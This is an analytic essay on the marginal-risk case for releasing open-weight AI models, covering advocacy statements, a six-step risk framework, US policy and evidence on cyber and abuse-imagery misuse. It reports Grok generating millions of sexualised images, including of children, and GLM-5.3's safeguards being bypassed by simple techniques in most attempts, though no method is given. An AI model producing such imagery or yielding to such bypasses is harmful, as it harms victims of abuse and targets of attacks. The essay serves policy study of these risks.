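# The marginal-risk case for open AI models as public goods

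## Who makes the case for open models, and what it claims

### Weights, open and closed

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that other people adapt to many uses, from chatbots to coding tools. Training sets the model's weights, which are billions of numbers stored in files. Anyone with those files and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Some developers publish the files for download, and models released this way are called open-weight models ("open foundation models" in some of the academic literature). Meta, the owner of Facebook, released its Llama models this way from 2023, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot do so today. People can use a closed model only through a service that its developer or a licensed host runs. The best models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are closed. Since 2023 a loose coalition of researchers,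 nonprofits and companies has argued that governments should leave open-weight releases alone because a release adds little danger to what already exists and its benefits go to everyone.

The operator of a closed model can monitor how customers use it, refuse requests, block an abuser or withdraw the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), the main academic paper on the question, describes how a developer loses these powers when it publishes a model's weights. People can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor them. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples, so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. (Customers can do some of this to a closed model too, if the developer sells fine-tuning.) The developer can't recall the model either, because people who have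 already downloaded the files can keep them and pass copies on even if the developer takes them off its site. In early 2023 Meta offered the first Llama weights only to researchers who applied for them, and within about two weeks copies were circulating on file-sharing networks.

Advocates often say "open source" where "open-weight" would be accurate, which annoys many software people. In software, open source means that anyone may read, change and reuse the code for any purpose. A developer who publishes only weights keeps back the training data and code that an outsider would need to rebuild the model or trace the origin of its faults. Critics also object to restrictive licences, such as Llama's, which required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission. Meta addressed only the licence complaint when it released Muse Glimmer, a small model, in August 2026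 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Willison (2026), a programmer, welcomed the change from the "janky" Llama licences in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*. Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, reports that Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, also approved of the licence but would not call the model fully open source because Meta had kept the data and code.

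### The argument in outline

Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model adds beyond a stated baseline, such as web search or the closed models that people can already use. A model that drafts phishing emails poses some risk, but its marginal risk is close to zero if a closed chatbot drafts them equally well for the same people.

A public good, such as street lighting, is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and that it is hard to keep anyone from using. Advocates count published weights as public goods because downloading the file does not use it up, although running a large model still takes expensive hardware.

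With those two terms, the case for open models goes roughly like this:

1. Publishing a model's weights adds little risk beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow.
2. Publishing them brings large benefits, which many people share.
3. Governments should restrict a beneficial technology only on evidence that it does added harm.
4. Governments should therefore leave open-weight models unrestricted until someone produces that evidence.

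Advocates argue at length for the first two premises and tend to take the third for granted, though I think the third is the crucial one. The first premise has a stronger version, that research shows the added risk is small, and a weaker one, that nobody has shown it is large. Kapoor and colleagues, who developed a framework for measuring added risk, mostly support the weaker version. They found that existing research on several kinds of misuse was too thin to settle the matter. The weaker version supports the conclusion only if the burden of proof lies on those who want to restrict open models. Someone who thinks developers should first show that their products are safe can accept all of the paper's findings and still reject the conclusion. The third premise is also harder to defend for open models than for most products, because a government that waits for evidence of harm cannot then recall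 the model.

### Mozilla's statement of October 2023

The coalition's first well-known text is Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published it on the eve of the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. The signatories first concede that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. But they write that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that experience has shown that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They call the belief that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and they warn that hasty regulation can concentrate power in ways that hurt competition.

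They then ask for investment in openness to support independent research into what AI systems can do and what harm they cause, increase public scrutiny (including through tools that let regulators monitor large systems), and lower barriers for newcomers who want to build responsible AI.

The statement is about a page long and contains no data. It appeals to experience to support its claim about scrutiny, but most of the relevant experience comes from software security, which is an imperfect guide. People who run flawed software want the fix because the flaw threatens them, whereas someone misusing a model has no reason to install a safer version. Scrutiny can still uncover bias, errors and accidents in open models, and the signatories' claim is stronger for those problems.

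They also acknowledge "different, and sometimes divergent, perspectives" on how developers should manage and release open-source AI. Their backgrounds make this plausible. Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral had open models to promote. Joy Buolamwini, whose research exposed racial and gender bias in commercial face analysis, and the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa had spent years criticising large technology companies. They all agreed that openness matters for safety, but that did not commit any of them to supporting the release of a particular model's weights.

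Mozilla's page lists 1,821 signatures. At least nine of the 2024 paper's 25 authors signed, including Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI and Joelle Pineau, then at Meta. So a good part of the team behind the most careful analysis of marginal risk had already publicly favoured openness. This is a reason to check their choice of baselines closely, but there is less reason for suspicion because the paper's conclusions about the evidence are much more cautious than the statement.

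### Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the most influential corporate version of the argument in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which he published with the Llama 3.1 models. He expected AI to develop in a similar way to operating systems, with Llama in the role of Linux. Large technology companies once each developed a closed version of Unix. Linux, which anyone could modify, began as the weaker product, gained ground as outside developers improved it, and now runs most cloud servers and mobile phones.

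He distinguishes unintentional from intentional harm. Unintentional harm occurs when a system causes harm that nobody running it intended, such as by giving bad health advice or, in more distant scenarios, pursuing a goal at humanity's expense. He thinks open models are safer in this respect because more people can examine them. Intentional harm is what a bad actor does with a model, and he applies a marginal-risk test to it. Models learn from information already on the internet, so he says the starting point should be whether a model helps someone do more harm than they could with what a quick Google search turns up.

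Using search as the baseline helps advocates of open models because it encourages people to compare only the facts retrieved, while a model can also combine facts and help a novice through the steps that go wrong. But search is a stricter baseline than existing models, because a developer could pass that easier test by pointing to other models that are just as dangerous.

Zuckerberg anticipates the first difficulty, granting that individuals may one day use AI to devise entirely new harms from public information. He argues that the balance of power will matter most at that point, because if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check smaller bad actors, much as Meta's systems catch abusers on its social networks. Unlike his argument about Google, this one allows that open models may add risk and claims that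 wide access will contain it. Whether defenders gain more than attackers is a separate empirical question.

Zuckerberg uses similar reasoning to answer people who want to close American models to keep them from China. He says this would fail. In a note that shares the letter's title, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, the blogger Hasnain quotes Zuckerberg's explanation that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy" and that most technology companies are nowhere near making it hard. In his view, closing models would therefore leave the leading systems with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while universities and startups went without. The argument's weak point is that lab security can improve. Theft also spreads a model less widely than publication, because a thief has little reason to share it.

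In the letter, Zuckerberg is open about what Meta stood to gain. He names his experience of building services under Apple's rules as a "major reason" for wanting an open AI ecosystem (Shibu, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*). He adds that Meta had saved billions by publishing its server and data-centre designs, and that publishing one model gives up little advantage while AI is advancing quickly, because better models soon follow. The technology writer M.G. Siegler found this last point persuasive for the moment but expected the pace to slow eventually. Meta also did not rely on selling access to models, so publishing them did not cut into its revenue. Doubters instead thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to disrupt the field with a free product, the news agency AFP reported in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’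 evangelist* (2024).

### What Meta has opened and closed since

A year later, Zuckerberg sounded more cautious in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short manifesto of 30 July 2025. He wrote that AI beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, recalled that he had already said on a podcast in 2024 that a large enough change in capabilities might make open release unsafe. But TechCrunch, in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, saw a possible change of priority, because the 2024 letter had forecast that Llama would lead the industry from 2025.

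Meta then launched its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing the weights. Only selected partners could use it outside Meta's own products, which, according to Fortune (2026), made it more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights) and can run on a laptop. The same day, Zuckerberg published an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. It calls the balance of power "the foundation of safety" and argues that defenders will have more computing power than attackers. He is less sure about biological and chemical weapons, and asks for "additional humility" because there are few historical precedents. He also gave Meta's independent board the power to approve safety criteria for releases, according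 to Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026).

Meta promised at the same time to open Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, described as its most advanced model on the market. Before releasing the weights, Meta announced newer, more advanced models on 12 October in *Muse Wonder* (2026) and offered them only through its developer interface and its coding product. Three days later, it released the promised model for download, with 816 billion parameters, and presented it in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta had given the model extra safety training because of its open release, and attached its own licence with "limited commercial terms".

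Meta now publishes strong models but keeps its strongest ones private. Caution about dangerous capabilities would explain this, and so would a wish to earn money from its best product. We can't tell which from the releases alone. Meta now has subscribers for its models, which matters because in 2024 Zuckerberg cited the lack of such a business as a reason to trust Meta's commitment to openness.

### The industry letter of July 2026

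By the summer of 2026, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts.

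Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let hospitals, universities and small firms use advanced AI without paying top prices, strengthen competition, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. On security, they argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask Washington to widen access to computing power, fund shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, but accept legal action against unlawful copying.

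Midway through, the signatories admit that open weights "carry real and distinct risks". The developer loses control, and others can hardly trace or reverse modified versions. This admission goes further than Mozilla's signatories did in 2023, when they replied that proprietary technology had the same problems. A risk distinct to open models is one that closed models do not pose, so it belongs in any estimate of marginal risk. The signatories do not try to estimate it. They argue instead that prohibition is the wrong response and call for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which restates the third premise of the argument.

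Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories on the first day, including Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Mozilla. Microsoft counted more than 270 by 3 August. The signatories were companies and organisations, whereas Mozilla had earlier collected the names of individuals. Although Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models, both signed within days, but Anthropic did not.

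Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and accepts much of the letter's case on access, competition and customer control. He disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He wants tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Both sides oppose a general ban, but Amodei wants the evidence before release, while the signatories want restrictions to wait until someone has demonstrated harm.

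Companies on both sides have a financial stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* notes that every additional model creates demand for Nvidia's chips. Cloud companies can rent out machines to run free models, and software firms that build on AI want it to be cheap. On the other side, Anthropic sells access to closed models and was preparing to list its shares after reaching a valuation of $965 billion in May, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused it of using safety arguments to protect its business. Amodei concedes that a ban on Chinese open models would shield American companies from competition, but denies that this was ever his aim.

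These interests only partly explain who signed, since OpenAI and Google signed despite having much the same business to protect as Anthropic. Anthropic may also be acting in its own interest even though it opposes a ban. The tests Amodei proposes would apply to Anthropic's models too, but if a test gave credit for monitoring and filters, closed models would pass more easily because their developers can keep those safeguards on.

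## The six-step test for added risk

### How open weights differ

Before measuring any risk, Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer recall the model, monitor its use or control how people customise it. More people can also get the model, and they can run and adapt it on their own hardware, though some lack the skill or computing power to use what they download.

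Running a model locally lets a hospital or bank use it without sending confidential records to another company, but it also lets an abuser work unobserved. Because the same properties produce both benefits and risks, listing them isn't enough to show how much harm a release adds.

The loss of monitoring is also a matter of degree. People can run open models through hosting services such as Amazon Bedrock. These hosts know which models they serve, so a developer could work with them to catch abuse. But some models, including many image generators, are small enough to run on a laptop, where no host can monitor their use.

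### The six steps

Marginal risk is a difference between two situations:

*marginal risk = risk with the release − risk under the baseline*

Suppose criminals would defraud 1,000 people a year with existing tools and 1,050 once a new model is released. The total risk is 1,050 victims a year, but the marginal risk of the release is 50. Defences affect both figures, because a phishing email caught by a spam filter harms nobody, whether a person or a model wrote it.

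To estimate the difference, Kapoor and colleagues adapt threat modelling, a method from computer security in which engineers work out who might attack a system, and how, before they decide what to protect. The analyst takes one misuse vector at a time, meaning one specific way of doing harm with a model, and goes through six steps:

1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who would do it. A lone hacker has different means from a state.
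2. Describe the existing risk, without open foundation models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical (such as spam filters) and legal, and how well they work.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, meaning harm that existing tools don't already allow and existing defences don't stop.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the new risk, including with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve.

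An analyst can also compare an open release with a closed one. In that case, they have to check how well the closed model's safeguards work in practice, since users sometimes get around those too.

### Finding software flaws

One of the paper's two worked examples is automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. The people who might misuse it range from lone hackers to states. They had good tools before open foundation models arrived, including fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing whether intruders could get into a system. Attackers also have an advantage from the start because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.

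Defenders can run the same tools first and patch what they find. They also layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose the whole system, and some companies pay bounties to outsiders who report bugs.

On marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for software flaws with an open foundation model. Sellers on the dark web advertised AI tools for this, but it was unclear whether the tools used open models. It was also not clear that keeping models closed would have helped. The closed ChatGPT and the open Llama 2 both found the flaw in the same piece of code, and a company monitoring such requests would struggle to tell an attacker from a programmer checking their own work.

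New defences looked promising. Researchers had used language models to increase the code coverage of a popular fuzzer, and Google was using them to explain malicious code to analysts. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

The paper therefore rates the marginal risk as low, assuming that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence will not shift dramatically as models improve. The rating depends heavily on these assumptions. The lack of known cases is weak support, because attackers seldom publish their methods. The rating also applies only to finding flaws with the models of early 2024, and the paper points out that writing malware needs a separate analysis.

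### Fake intimate images

The other worked example is sexual imagery made by digitally altering pictures of a person without their consent. The makers are typically individuals or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, and they target people they know as well as celebrities. They used Photoshop long before generative AI, and later used face-swapping programs. One Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. The older technology is still in use. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) lists a face-swapping program as the most popular generator of such images on the code-sharing site GitHub.

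The existing defences were weak. The software ran on ordinary computers and had spread too widely for anyone to recall it, so victims depended mainly on websites to take the images down.

Open foundation models made the problem worse in two ways. Users could fine-tune a model on photographs of a particular person and share it for people with no editing skill to use. They could also easily remove the safeguards that a closed model's developer could use to block such requests. Kapoor and colleagues cite several real incidents and rate the marginal risk as considerable.

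They saw no feasible way to stop the spread of generators that can run on a phone. They thought cracking down on versions tailored to abuse and acting against the images themselves could both work, though encrypted and anonymous channels would limit both. Safeguards on future models would not affect those already in circulation.

Later evidence supports the rating. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants that depict identifiable people, nearly all of them on the hosting site Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 variants they examined more closely, 96% targeted women. These figures count models and downloads, not images, and some of the models may have had no sexual purpose. Creators tagged about 15% of the models "sexy" and far fewer with anything more explicit,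 although the site's ban on sexual depictions of real people gave creators a reason to avoid such tags.

People had been able to download Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, since 2022. In the same data, monthly uploads of deepfake variants jumped when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open generator, in August 2024. Hawkins and colleagues can't tell how many users were new and how many had switched, but the timing suggests that a stronger open model can add risk even when others are already available.

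They also found reason to think that hosting sites can help. Civitai forbids models that produce photorealistic images of minors, and the researchers found no such models there.

A closed generator caused a major scandal in early 2026. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted more than 4.4 million images on the social network X in nine days, and The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). Neither estimate measures how many of the images showed real people who had not consented.

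Grok supports the paper's warning against assuming that closed models are safer. A closed model reduces risk only if its operator uses its controls, and a careless operator raises the baseline risk, which makes an open release look less harmful by comparison. But X could at least correct Grok after release. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that people in minimal clothing appeared in about half of its sample of Grok's images on X in late December and in under 10% by mid-January. Grok's own website and app still produced much more explicit pictures, and IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that WIRED found dozens of sexualised deepfakes there months later. Nobody could have made even this partial correction to copies of Stable Diffusion on people's own computers.

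The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that open models remain the "tool of choice" for people who make AI images of child sexual abuse. The foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, has seen offenders on dark-web forums advise against cloud services such as Grok's image generator for fear that the operator could trace them. Some forums ban members who try these services. This is unusually direct evidence of marginal risk over closed models, because offenders themselves say they prefer open models for the lack of monitoring. However, the evidence comes from communities that prize anonymity, and more casual offenders may be less careful.

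The Internet Watch Foundation recorded 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Open video models became much more widely available that year, but the charity's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that the count also depends on where its analysts look.

### Seven earlier studies

Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to assess earlier research. They picked one study for each of seven misuse vectors and scored how fully it dealt with each step.

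| Misuse vector | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | New defences | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised phishing | full | partial | none | none | partial | none |
| Cyberattacks | partial | none | partial | none | partial | none |
| Disinformation | full | partial | none | none | partial | full |
| Biological weapons | full | none | partial | none | none | none |
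| Voice-cloning scams | full | partial | partial | partial | partial | full |
| Fake intimate images | full | partial | none | partial | partial | none |
| Child sexual abuse images | full | full | full | full | full | full |

Most of the studies described the threat well but gave too little detail on what would happen without open models. Four gave no evidence of marginal risk. The disinformation study, for example, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but did not cover the cost of distributing it, which is probably much larger.

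The only study to cover all six steps, by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff in 2023, supports concern about open models. They found that photorealistic computer-generated images still made up less than 1% of the child abuse material on the forums they examined, and that most of these images came from Stable Diffusion and its offshoots. They explained why watermarks and monitoring would not work well on a model whose users control the weights.

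Seven hand-picked studies are a small sample, and some of them were not designed to compare open models with anything else. A low score means that a study does not, on its own, show that open models increase the risk. Kapoor and colleagues say that it doesn't make the study wrong.

Gopal and colleagues' 2023 biosecurity study omitted four of the six steps, more than any other study. They asked whether releasing the weights of future language models would give many people access to pandemic agents. They made it clear enough that the threat was someone without training obtaining and creating a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. But they did not examine how such a person might do this without a model. They mentioned some obstacles, such as the small number of researchers able to assemble an influenza virus, but not others, such as controls on buying raw materials.

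It also did not compare the model's answers with what is on the internet, or test whether users could get the same help from a closed model by tricking or fine-tuning it. It recommended legal liability and insurance without evidence that either would work. It did not examine its assumptions about future models, although those assumptions could raise or lower the estimate.

Kapoor and colleagues add that two studies from January 2024 found no significant advantage of language models over the internet for finding the information needed for a biological attack, and that information may not be the main obstacle. These are good reasons to doubt that Gopal and colleagues measured marginal risk. They help less with the question Gopal and colleagues asked, which was about future models, because tests of 2024 models can't establish how much risk a much more capable model would add.

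### Missing evidence and the burden of proof

Defenders of open models can conclude from this review that the models add little risk only if the studies would have detected a large added risk. A study that never compares open models with a baseline would look the same whether the added risk was large or small, so it should barely change anyone's estimate.

A lack of evidence is more informative for some harms than for others. Phishing and fake images are common and have victims who complain, so people would probably notice a sharp increase. With biological weapons, the first clear evidence might be an outbreak.

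Kapoor and colleagues don't make that mistake, but their advice to governments favours open release. They say policymakers can consider further intervention once research has reduced the uncertainty, and "if the marginal risks are shown to be significant enough to warrant concern". They also want sufficient justification for any rule that would impose heavy compliance costs on open developers. In effect, this puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which the six steps don't require.

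There are decent arguments for placing the burden of proof on either side. Restrictions hurt many harmless users, and no developer can prove a general-purpose model safe against every misuse. But unlike a mistaken delay, which a government can end, a mistaken release can't be undone. Developers also have the model first, so they are best placed to test it. The disagreement is about how bad the worst plausible misuse would be and how much harm a delay would do.

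Waiting for evidence is more reasonable for misuses whose harm builds up gradually and in public than for those where a single case could kill thousands of people.

### What the test leaves out

Even a complete analysis would not settle whether a developer should publish. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh marginal risk against benefits, or count what society loses when a developer holds a model back. It can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. It can show where organisations need to cooperate, but it can't make them do so. Developers of image models, for example, need help from Civitai and social networks to limit abuse.

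In a footnote, the paper also sets aside the possibility of AI systems taking over, calling it speculative. It therefore doesn't address the main concern of people who oppose open weights for that reason.

The test considers one misuse at a time, but a developer releases a model for every use at once. A decision about release therefore depends on the added risks from all misuses together, which could be large even if each is small.

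### The US government's version

Marginal risk soon entered government policy. In October 2023, President Biden had ordered a report on open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, received 332 public comments and published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024.

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. Open models had to pose more of the risk than closed models did, they had to pose more of it than other technologies did (including search engines and smaller AI models), and future open models had to add to the risk from existing ones. This test is stricter than the 2024 paper's, which lets the analyst choose the comparison. NTIA included the third condition because a restriction does little about weights that people have already downloaded.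 But it warned that its approach "does not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" just because equally unsafe systems exist.

The agency found that open models did increase the marginal risk of child abuse images and fake intimate images, although the fake pictures of Taylor Swift that spread online in early 2024 came from a closed generator. But its report covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, which features prominently in this kind of abuse, has 860 million. A restriction based on that size threshold would not have applied to the models with the clearest record of harm.

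NTIA thought the marginal risk of open models was still unclear for biological weapons and cyberattacks. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It recommended leaving open weights unrestricted for now while the government collected evidence and compared it with thresholds for each risk. It also recommended that the government prepare to act, for example by restricting access to models if the marginal risks came to substantially outweigh the marginal benefits.

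This left the burden of proof with the government, but NTIA recognized that evidence of danger might arrive only after a release. It proposed watching the leading closed models for early warning, because open models tend to match them within months or years, an interval it called the "policymaking runway". It also wanted the government to decide which models should undergo testing before their developers publish the weights. The plan depends on open models staying behind closed ones for long enough, and on officials being able to act in that time. The agency said the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks and respond to them effectively.

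## How the baseline and stronger models change the answer

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

NTIA's third condition compares a new open model with those already in circulation, so each dangerous release makes the next one look safer. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, names the two possible comparisons. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023, and it stays fixed. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it changes whenever someone releases a stronger one. According to the paper, developers don't consistently specify which one they use.

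A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack in a given year was 1% before modern AI, and each of ten model releases raises it by a tenth.

| Releases so far | Yearly chance of an attack | Rise over the previous release | Rise over the pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 1.61% | 10% | 61% |
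| 10 | 2.59% | 10% | 159% |

A regulator who tolerates a 10% rise in risk over existing models approves all ten releases and ends up with a yearly chance of about 2.6%. A regulator who tolerates a 50% rise over the pre-AI baseline approves the first four and blocks the fifth.

Developers can also pass the moving test by taking small steps. A model that raised the risk by 21% would fail, but a developer could publish two models in a row that each add 10% and reach the same total. The test also doesn't limit how often developers release models. Ten developers who each publish one model a year would cover the whole table in a year.

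Real releases will follow a less regular curve. Some will add no risk, a few may add a lot at once, and better defences can reduce the total.

### Pointing to other people's models

Some companies' own safety rules account for the moving baseline. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks for advanced AI by October 2025. At least six, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, judged risk partly by what competitors had released, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the London nonprofit GovAI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's framework let the company relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to judge that relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it promised to stay more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that if criminals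 can already use an unprotected model, protecting a second one achieves little.

Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if criminals know about the unprotected model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using the two together. They find the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, since models with different strengths may do more harm when combined. The reasoning doesn't apply to accidents, because a model that gives bad health advice harms more people as more people use it, whatever other companies have released.

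This matters for open models because a closed developer can cite an unprotected open model as its reason for relaxing its own safeguards. An open release can therefore raise the risk from closed models too, and an analyst who studies only how people use the open model will miss that.

Meta's February 2025 framework set the most permissive test, treating a model's risk as critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If two models could each enable the same attack, neither is necessary, so neither counts as critical, even though the attack could not happen if both developers had withheld their models. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops cancer after breathing asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine owner can truthfully say that its own precautions would not have prevented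 the cancer, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

The mine owner's excuse works only if we take the other owners' conduct as given. AI developers who count only the risk their own release adds make the same assumption, even though they could agree to hold back together or ask governments to set limits for all of them.

### The case against a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline has the opposite fault. Once the total is over the limit, a regulator using one can't tell a harmless release from a harmful one. Suppose someone in the invented example wants to publish an eleventh model with exactly the same abilities as the tenth, under the same conditions. Attackers would gain next to nothing from it, but the regulator with the pre-AI baseline still sees a rise of 159% and blocks the model. The public loses the model's benefits and gets almost no safety in return.

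The moving baseline helps a regulator judge what blocking a particular release would achieve, while the fixed baseline helps a society judge whether the total risk has grown too large. The ICML paper allows for both, recommending that developers specify their baseline, be more open about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. But nobody is responsible for the total, and a developer that withholds its own model can't recall the models that others have published.

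Caution also has drawbacks. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that if open models have to stay behind closed ones, everyone who needs capable AI will depend on a few firms whose systems they can't inspect or adapt. Licensing and liability rules also fall hardest on open developers, who can't control what other people do with their weights. The commentary therefore calls for restrictions only where the evidence of harm reaches a minimum level of confidence. But it accepts that governments could require independent testing before release, which is close to what Amodei proposed a year later.

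The case rested partly on the claim that even the best models of August 2025 gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim has quickly become outdated in cybersecurity.

### How far open models trail in hacking

Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk of automated flaw-finding as low partly because they assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools. If those tools are closed, the lag between closed and open models is a rough estimate of how long defenders keep that advantage.

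In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an estimate titled *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The strongest open model in it was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). On 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

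CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. But CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

AISI treats the network result as the weaker of its two comparisons because it had fewer networks than tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-guarded company. But AISI made no special effort to get the open models to perform at their best, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

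The open models were also cheaper. A long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget can make more attempts with an open model, so it can add risk even when it is no more capable than a closed one.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build sophisticated exploits (code that takes advantage of security flaws) on its own. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat this jump. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

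日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, which was about two months old. Ability is not the same as risk, but an increase this large would stand out even against a moving baseline.

Anthropic published its own tests in late September. GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. The larger difference was in the safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increases what malicious people can do, though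 they accept that it can also help defenders.

Whether GLM-5.3 added much risk depends on which models count as already available. It added little to what the best models could do, because Mythos Preview could already do slightly more. But Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so GLM-5.3 was a large advance on what criminals could already use. A post-AI baseline is misleading unless it includes only models that likely attackers can use, and accounts for the safeguards they would face.

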